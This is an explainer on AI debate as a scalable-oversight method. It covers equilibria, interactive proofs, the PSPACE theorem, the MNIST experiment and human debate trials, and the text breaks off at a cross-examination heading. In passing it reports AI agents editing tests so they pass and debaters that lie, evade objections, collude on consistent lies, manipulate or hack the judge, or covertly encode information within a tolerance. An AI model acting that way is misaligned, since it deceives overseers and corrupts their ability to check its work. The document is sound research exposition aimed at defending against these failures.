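# Equilibrium Arguments for Honesty in AI Debate and Their Revisions

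## Background: zero-sum games, equilibria and interactive proofs

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a weaker judge, either a person or a stand-in for one, whose verdict sets each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that honest argument would be the winning strategy. By convention, Alice is the debater who proposes and defends an answer, and Bob is the debater who opposes her. Theoretical work on debate looks for rules under which honesty wins. It draws on game theory and on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory are needed to solve problems.

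Training by reward requires someone to score every output. For some tasks, people can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where people cannot do even this, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. The finished paper may show no sign of this, so a judge who rewards papers that look sound will also reward the practice. Li, Xun and colleagues also note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming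 environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. Researchers call the general problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In debate, a strategy specifies what to say at every point, given everything said so far. A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Debate is zero-sum whenever the judge must pick one winner.

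Matching pennies is a simple zero-sum game. Two players each lay down a coin; the first wins a point from the second if the coins show the same side and loses a point if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who tosses the coin breaks even on average against anybody. Game theorists call a randomised choice a mixed strategy and a choice without randomness a pure strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value, a number *v* such that the first player can secure an average payoff of at least *v* and the second can hold the first to at most *v*. In matching pennies, *v* is 0.

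A theorem about debate may show that honesty is an equilibrium in any of several senses, and a small game illustrates the differences. The table is from Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Up is dominant for the row player, since it yields 1 rather than 0 against Left and 3 rather than 2 against Right. The column player has no dominant strategy, because Left is better against Up and Right is better against Down.

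A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in this game is Up with Left. The column player expects Up and replies with Left, and both players receive 1.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees it and plays a best reply. If the row player leads and commits to Down, the column player's best reply is Right, and the leader receives 2 instead of 1. The commitment must be binding, because a row player who merely announced Down would be tempted to switch to Up and collect 3, and the column player, foreseeing this, would play Left. A leader who can commit to a mixture does even better. If the row player commits to Up with probability 49 per cent and Down with probability 51 per cent, the column player still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49.

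This game is not zero-sum, and in zero-sum games much of the difference disappears. Conitzer shows that the mixed strategies a leader should commit to in a zero-sum game are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) also show that a player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. But Conitzer's result depends on the leader being able to randomize. In matching pennies, a leader loses nothing by openly committing to a coin toss, but loses every time if forced to commit to heads or to tails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a game in which each side picks a single strategy from its own finite set, so who moves first matters in that game.

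The two guarantees differ in the order of "there is" and "for every". If honesty is dominant for Bob, there is one honest strategy that does at least as well as any other Bob could use, for every Alice. In a Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as leader, for every dishonest Alice there is some Bob who beats her, possibly a different Bob each time.

That order matters for training, because debaters learn by playing against opponents who are themselves still learning. A dominant strategy is a fixed target, since switching to it never lowers a debater's payoff, however badly the opponent currently plays. A Nash equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the value of the game, but it need not be the best reply to a half-trained opponent. In matching pennies, if one player starts to favour heads, the other does better by no longer choosing at random, and the two can keep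 cycling through strategies as each adapts to the other. In the Stackelberg case, the follower has to find a new reply whenever the leader changes strategy. Li and colleagues therefore hold that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice, though this is a practical judgement and not a theorem. Dominance also requires only that a strategy do at least as well as the alternatives, which allows ties, so a dishonest debater who is already winning has no incentive to change.

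### What a judge can settle: P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources they require. For debate, these classes are best described by what a judge with limited resources can decide. To analyze debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question 100 symbols long, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

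The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such a judge can settle alone. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a written proof that the judge can check, even if the judge could not have found it alone. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A colouring that works proves the answer is "yes", and the judge can check it quickly. There is no similarly obvious proof of a "no", because going through all the colourings would take far too long.

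Two players who disagree can help the judge decide harder questions. Barrington and Maciel's *Proofs, Games, and Alternation* (2000) gives the example of whether an electronic circuit is the smallest one that computes its function. Alice says that it is. If Bob disagrees, he must produce a smaller circuit that he says computes the same function. Alice then names an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and the judge runs both circuits on that input. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she is right, even though the judge examines only one of an enormous number of rival circuits.

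Solving a problem in P means deciding whether *H*(*q*) holds for the question *q*. For a problem in NP, it means deciding whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds. For the circuit problem, it means deciding whether for every *y* there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *y*, *x*) holds. Each further move adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE.

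PSPACE is usually defined as the set of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. The running time can be enormous because a computer can reuse memory. For example, a 100-bit counter runs through 2¹⁰⁰ values before it repeats. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) proved that this definition and the one based on games pick out the same problems. They studied computations with two kinds of branching step, one that leads to "yes" if at least one continuation does, like Alice's moves, and one that leads to "yes" only if all continuations do, like Bob's.

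The proof contains the basic idea behind every debate protocol that works by splitting claims into smaller ones. Barrington and Maciel present it as a game. Suppose Alice claims that a certain computation reaches the answer "yes" within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That is too many steps to write down, so she instead states the complete contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, which is a short message because the memory is small. This splits her claim into two, one about each half of the computation. If the original claim was false, at least one of the new claims is also false, and Bob challenges that one. Alice then states the midpoint of the challenged half, Bob challenges again, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's original claim was true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and the final step will be correct whichever halves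 Bob challenges.

The converse is easier to prove. A computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such game by exploring the lines of play one after another, because it needs to store only the current line.

Bob has the harder job here because he has to know which half is false. The theorem sets no limit on the players' computing power, so he always knows. Much of the later work on debate starts from the fact that real debaters have limited computing power.

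### Interactive proofs with a single prover

A weak judge can also check a powerful party's claims without an opponent present. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. Completeness requires that if the statement is true, the prover can convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness requires that if the statement is false, no prover strategy can convince the verifier except with small probability. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) sets these probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, but the exact figures hardly matter because the verifier can make the chance of error as small as desired by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result.

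Arora and Barak illustrate interactive proofs with a woman, Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur doubts it, so he tests her repeatedly. Each time, he tosses a coin to decide which drink goes on the left, pours them into unmarked cups behind her back, and asks her to name them. After 50 correct answers in a row he can believe her, since someone guessing would have only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of getting them all right. Arthur doesn't need to be able to taste the difference himself, and he only has to trust that his coin tosses are random.

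If the verifier uses no randomness, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary proof, so interaction never gets beyond NP. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that with a randomized verifier, the problems that have interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those in PSPACE. A single prover facing random questions can therefore establish as much as two unlimited players who argue before a judge.

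A verifier cannot replace Bob in the midpoint game just by choosing a half at random each round. If only one half were false at every stage, the verifier would pick it with probability 1/2 each time, and would follow the false claim through all 100 rounds with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in their lecture *IP = PSPACE*, explain how algebra solves this problem. The protocol translates each claim about the computation into a claim about the value of a polynomial. At each halving, Alice must supply a single polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 represent the two half-claims. The verifier then picks a random point, usually neither 0 nor 1, and Alice must defend the polynomial's value there. If she started from a false claim, her polynomial differs from the true one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always leads to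 another false claim, which the verifier catches at the last step.

### The human-judgement oracle

Translating a computation into polynomials requires its exact code, and human judgement has no such code. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which takes a question written as a string of bits and returns yes or no in one step, without revealing how it reached the answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives both the debaters and the judge access to the oracle. A real person answers the judge's questions, while a debater predicts what a person would say, using its earlier training and experience in debates. Only the judge's questions require human labour, so theorists count them carefully in theorems about debate. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as a search result or a camera reading.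 In one version, its answers are partly random to allow for the fuzziness of human judgement.

The model also defines the correct answer as whatever follows from the oracle's replies. A judge with a consistent bias is right by definition, so a guarantee stated in these terms does not protect against the bias.

The equality of IP and PSPACE no longer holds when computations can query a black-box oracle, but competition between two debaters still helps. The midpoint game, for instance, never requires examining the judge's internal workings. It ends with one disputed step, which can be a query to the oracle.

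Completeness and soundness carry over to debate, where completeness means that a debater who defends a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a debater who defends a wrong answer can be beaten. In an interactive proof the verifier enforces soundness alone, but in a debate Bob has to do it, so the guarantee depends on what Bob can compute. The 2023 definition requires an honest Alice to win with probability above 1/2 against every possible Bob when the answer is yes, and an honest Bob to do the same against every possible Alice when the answer is no. If those probabilities reach 1, honesty is a dominant strategy for whichever debater is defending the correct answer. The 2026 theorem on prover-estimator debate keeps the requirement to win against every possible opponent only for completeness. For soundness, its proof constructs Bob by playing a given Alice repeatedly against herself.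 This can begin only once her strategy is fixed, so the resulting equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader.

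## The 2018 debate game and its claim that honesty wins

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following written instructions such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Debates are used only in training. Afterwards, users can take the system's opening answer without running a debate, because training has already favoured answers that hold up in one.

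"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement could change the judge's mind. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, since Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

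The debaters leave out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The complete case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply to it, every reply to those replies, and so on. A debate follows a single path through that tree. If each statement had ten sensible replies, a debate with six replies would be one of a million possible debates. One path can represent the whole tree only if both debaters choose their statements well. "AI Safety via Debate" compares this to Go, where a single game is evidence about the best opening move if both players are strong.

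Two of the rules differ from those of ordinary debate. Nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas speakers in human competitive debate lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. "AI safety via debate" suggests that human judges might find this second rule unintuitive and go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it had been caught misleading them on another.

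The basic game also needs adjusting for large tasks. If the answer is a 100-page report, the judge cannot read it all, so the debaters quote short extracts. The rules must ensure that these extracts are genuine, since debaters cannot usefully argue about a fact that nobody reveals, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads. To save human time, developers can train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most debates.

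### The central claim and three hopes

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it.

The authors tried this out with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. They could say anything they liked about it, and each could reveal one genuine pixel. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Often she doesn't need to reveal it, because Bob could use his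 own pixel to expose any false statement about a colour, and he concedes the point by not using it. The authors found it extremely difficult to lie in this game against people who knew how to play. However, they ran no formal trial, and they mention in the accompanying blog post that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope three more things are true. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that some form of self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. The third is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without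 any safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to train them differently.

The paper proves a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is an algorithm that never errs and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem supports the first of these hopes but has no bearing on whether training works. The paper does not prove any of the hopes for human judges.

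### Theorem 1: optimal play solves any problem in PSPACE

Theorem 1 states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof first determines who wins a debate under a given judge, then finds a suitable judge for each problem.

Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no on a question *q*. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and Alice finishes with *z*. The judge then computes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*), and Alice wins if the result is 1.

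To find out who wins under optimal play, start from the end. Once *x* and *y* are on the table, Alice can win if there is some *z* that makes *H* equal 1. One move earlier the choice is Bob's, so Alice's opening *x* is safe only if such a *z* exists for every *y* he might pick. Since she chooses *x* herself, she can force a win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the formula is false, then for every *x* there is a *y* to which Alice has no good answer, and Bob can force a win by finding it. One of the two therefore always has a winning strategy, and the truth of the formula determines which.

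The same reasoning works for any number of statements, each of which adds one ∃ or ∀. Debates with *n* statements, for a fixed *n*, decide the problems at level *n* of the polynomial hierarchy, where P is level 0 and NP is level 1. The vacation question needs only level 2 if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names a place, Bob can name any other, and Alice can be sure of winning only if hers is the best.

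The second part of the proof uses a textbook theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind, with polynomially many alternations and an *H* that runs in polynomial time. The midpoint game from the previous section shows how. Alice's statements give the contents of the computer's memory halfway through the disputed stretch of computation, Bob's replies say which half he disputes, and *H* checks the single step that remains. With that *H*, the formula is true exactly when the answer to *q* is yes, which completes the proof.

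The debater who defends the correct answer therefore has a dominant strategy. The theorem applies to debaters with assigned sides, but its conclusion largely holds when debaters choose their own answers. A debater who picks the true answer can beat one who picks the false answer. Two debaters who both give the false answer are not in equilibrium, because they cannot both be certain of winning, so at least one would gain by switching to the true answer.

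The theorem is weaker than the first hope in two ways. It guarantees that the correct answer wins, but not that each statement along the way is honest. A debater who is bound to lose can say anything, since no statement changes the payoff. The theorem also lets the designer choose a new judge for each problem. With a human judge, *H* is fixed by how that person judges, and nobody has shown that human judgement is an *H* of the right kind. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

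### A debate about counting primes

The 2018 paper gives counting as one example of a problem that suits debate. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes up to a very large number is hard. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25.

The judge asks Alice how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, and gets the count for the upper half by subtraction. Her two counts must add up to 26, but the true counts add up to 25, so at least one of hers is too high. Bob challenges that one. Alice must then split the challenged count the same way, and the process repeats. The table shows one way the debate could go.

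| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, **11 in 51–100** |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, **5 in 76–100** |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, **3 in 89–100** |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | **2 in 89–94**, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | **2 in 89–91**, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, **1 in 91** |
| 91 | 1 | 0 | |

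Bold type marks the count that Bob challenges. After six splits, Alice is committed to 91 being prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. Alice could have divided her total differently, for example by claiming 20 primes in the lower half and 6 in the upper, but she would still have had to overstate the count for one half. If she had said 25 at the start, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

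The outcome depends on Bob choosing correctly every time. If he had challenged the range 1–50 after the first split, he would have disputed a correct count of 15. Alice could then have told the truth for the rest of the debate and won, even though her original claim was false.

For numbers up to 100, Bob can count the primes directly. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, which have about 60 digits, the debate needs only 200 splits, and the judge does 200 subtractions and one primality test. But Bob may have to compute the exact number of primes in enormous ranges. *Computing π(N)* (Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic, 2022) gives an elementary method for counting the primes up to *N* in a number of steps that grows roughly as the square root of *N*, matching the best earlier method. *A Note on Algorithms for Computing pₙ* (2025) gives the same growth rate for the best methods. For *N* = 2²⁰⁰, that means around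 10³⁰ steps. An honest Alice has to do similar work, because she must give a correct count at every midpoint.

Theorem 1 avoids the difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify this as the main limitation of the original framework, because the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. A Bob with limited computing power could still choose halves at random, and that would often be enough against a liar who invented plausible counts, because both halves would usually be wrong. A more dangerous opponent is an Alice who can compute the true counts and hide her one error where Bob cannot find it. Researchers later found obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort.

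### How far the likeness to interactive proofs goes

The prime-counting debate resembles an interactive proof because a weak party checks a claim it could not have worked out alone. Interactive proofs and debates between unlimited debaters can both decide any problem in PSPACE. Shamir's verifier uses polynomials and random tests to catch a false claim. In a debate, Bob points out which half of the claim is false, so the judge needs neither algebra nor randomness, and the honest side wins with certainty instead of high probability.

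In exchange, the judge has to rely on Bob. When Alice wins a debate, the judge learns only that Bob failed to refute her. That is strong evidence that she is right if Bob is as capable as Alice and tried his best to win, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

Complexity theorists had studied rival provers long before the AI proposal. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that the problems in PSPACE are exactly those for which such a voter can decide reliably after reading a fixed number of bits, however long the question is. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, and the voter uses a small number of coin tosses to pick which bits to read. If the player arguing for yes is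 right and plays correctly, the voter always decides in that player's favour. If the answer is no, the voter may decide wrongly with some bounded probability.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result for a judge who uses no randomness. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's own computation, one logic gate at a time. Bob either accepts it or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message to find the gate, then reads and checks its three values. If the judge's full procedure takes *m* gates, the judge reads about log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or roughly 33 for a billion gates. For functions that depend on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least about log₂(*n*) bits.

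This makes debate seem to need very little human time, but only under strong assumptions. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and both know the judge's procedure gate by gate. Nobody could write out a person's judgement in that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and questions of human value.

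### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, language models could not hold an open-ended argument well enough to test the proposal directly, so Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an entire image and argued over which digit it showed, while the judge saw only a few pixels. The researchers could not easily arrange for debaters who think better than the judge, so they used debaters who saw more of the image.

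The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from six pixels chosen at random from the non-black part of the image. A second judge was trained on four pixels. Both judges stayed fixed during the debates, because training a judge alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the correct digit 59.4 per cent of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2 per cent.

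In each debate, one debater was honest and the other lied. Both stated their digit at the start, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which digit better fitted the revealed pixels. For every image, the authors played out all nine lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

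The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the test images when the judge received six pixels and on 85.2 per cent when it received four. Moving second helped the honest debater slightly. In the six-pixel games, it won 90.4 per cent of the time when it moved second and 87.4 per cent when it moved first.

When the liar did not have to name its lie in advance, the honest debater's win rate dropped sharply, to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. In this version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its story during the game. The paper connects this result with its explanation of why debates can be short, which is that a debater who has committed to a position leaves the opponent fewer possible arguments to answer.

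Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. "AI Safety via Debate" suggests that the rules were partly to blame. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have white, but the game allowed debaters to show only non-black pixels.

The experiment shows that a debater arguing for the truth can have an advantage when both sides select evidence for a weak judge. It did not test the second hope, that training leads to honest debaters, because it involved no training. At each move, a search program with full access to the judge tried thousands of continuations and chose the most promising pixel. This approximates optimal play, the subject of Theorem 1. The debaters also did not choose whether to be honest; the authors inferred from the win rates that honesty would be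 the better choice.

### The authors' own doubts

Irving and colleagues discuss at length how debate could fail, and many of their worries concern the judge. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to dislodge it, particularly if his argument uses premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, or training people to judge better. They also think it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence. They take the PSPACE result to indicate a threshold of competence above which the judge no longer limits what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an open question. Later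 researchers have built formal models of judges who make mistakes.

Judges may also fail to follow the debate. The authors imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge does not know. One debater says the first error is in a certain lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check from its logical form without knowing what all the words mean. Because the debater has said where the first error is, they cannot switch to a new objection each time one fails. The authors expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

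Some conclusions also depend on many pieces of evidence at once, while a debate examines only one line of argument. Prime counting avoids this problem because the partial results are simply added together, so if the total is wrong, one of the parts must be wrong. It is less clear what Bob should attack when Alice's conclusion rests on a dozen weak indications, each reasonable on its own. "AI safety via debate" suggests that debaters state their confidence in every point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. The paper also notes that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

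The midpoint method can fail when the debaters disagree about the typical outcome of a simulation in which each step involves chance. Alice can choose random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result, just as each toss in a run of a hundred heads is unremarkable by itself. Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing all the random choices in advance would restore the theorem, but the authors doubted that any practical system could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

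Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody can tell. "AI safety via debate" proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance if it can defend that admission. If judges are too lenient about this, the best strategy may be to argue that nothing can be known for certain, which would make debate useless. Developers will notice if debaters admit ignorance too often, but they may miss the opposite failure, in which Alice answers confidently when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob cannot show that her confidence is unjustified.

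Even with perfect judges, training might not produce honest debaters. No theory guarantees that self-play converges to optimal play in general, although it had worked well in Go and other games. The paper describes a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Practical systems will in any case reach only approximately optimal play, and the paper gives no solid argument that debaters close to the equilibrium are close to honest. A debater who expects to lose also has a reason to try risky arguments, including misleading ones, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Judges could reduce this incentive by giving graded scores instead of a simple win or loss.

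The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Developers can arrange this by using the same network for both sides. "AI safety via debate" also considers letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. That would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute before the judge.

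"AI safety via debate" also acknowledges that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest would not help, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. A sufficiently capable system might manipulate the judge psychologically, or break into the software that runs the debate so that both sides win. The main defence in either case is Bob's incentive to report what Alice is doing. The paper considers it unlikely that a single short sentence could take control of a person's mind, so it recommends keeping statements short.

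Playing the debate game well may also take more capability than knowing the answer, in which case systems trained by debate would be weaker than others of the same size. Irving and colleagues add in their blog post that debaters use more computation than systems trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that use less computation might outcompete debate. Debate was also never meant to address every safety problem. For example, a system might behave well in training and badly on unfamiliar inputs, and developers would need other methods to prevent that.

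"AI Safety via Debate" first recommends that future work develop a richer theory, because Theorem 1 leaves out judges' errors and debaters' limits. It also calls for experiments and notes that some do not require better AI. People can play the judge and both debaters, with experts who have more time or information than the judge taking the place of the AI debaters.

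## Trials with human debaters and the rules they led to

A team at OpenAI ran debates with people in all three roles in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If rules could be found that let laypeople reward good answers instead, developers could use similar rules to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

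### Physics questions and lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces exactly as much water as it becomes when it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other used any means available to defend a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

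A good question was one that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. The debaters also had to know why the answer was correct. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody involved could explain it.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked, and the judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team planned to compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments or had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but debates also failed with very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team concluded that the rules were at fault. From then on, its members mostly ran the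 debates among themselves, looking for dishonest tactics that worked and changing the rules to stop them.

The team screened outside judges for later trials with a test that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one wrong in a set of physics problems that were much easier than the debate questions. The physics condition excluded people who might have solved the puzzle without the debate. The team also appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as a judge and settled disputes over a puzzle's wording without seeing the debate.

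Barnes said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. Neither write-up gives win rates before and after a rule change, so each rule is supported by example debates and argument.

### Evasion: structured claims and recursion

Theorem 1 assumes that Bob can force the debate onto the flaw in Alice's argument, but in free-text debates he often couldn't. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and changed the subject with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

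A more attentive judge would not have solved this. Barnes gave Filan the example of a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the physicists can.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters. Both then list objections to the other's argument, and each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or it reaches a maximum depth, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The team had also noticed that an honest debater did worse when the opponent had already set the terms of the discussion, and simultaneous moves dealt with this problem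 too.

The judge must also decide how to treat objections that nobody pursued. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume they would probably have accepted any conceded objection, but were fairly sure that this rule was wrong. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that is more likely than that to succeed, even a weak one. The honest debater may then concede the objection because contesting it would be riskier.

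Judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on. This assumption does no harm at equilibrium if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. It could be a problem in training, where both debaters may start out dishonest and the judge may not reliably reward the one who lies less.

### Misleading implications: debating which answer is better

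A debater can also mislead with true statements. In some trials the dishonest debater broke the problem down in an unhelpful way and then made only correct claims, which together seemed to support the wrong answer. Under the recursive rules the honest debater had to pick a claim to attack, but none was false.

Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose this question as the subject of the next round and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking whether claims were true, since some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald", are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Debaters instead propose rival answers to a question and argue over which is better.

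This rule protects the verdict, but a debater can still influence what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a later protocol in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation and loses a challenge only if her report is wrong by more than a set tolerance. She can shade her reports within that tolerance to convey information about an unrelated question, with little effect on her chance of winning. Each report reveals little, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

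### Ambiguity: cross-examination

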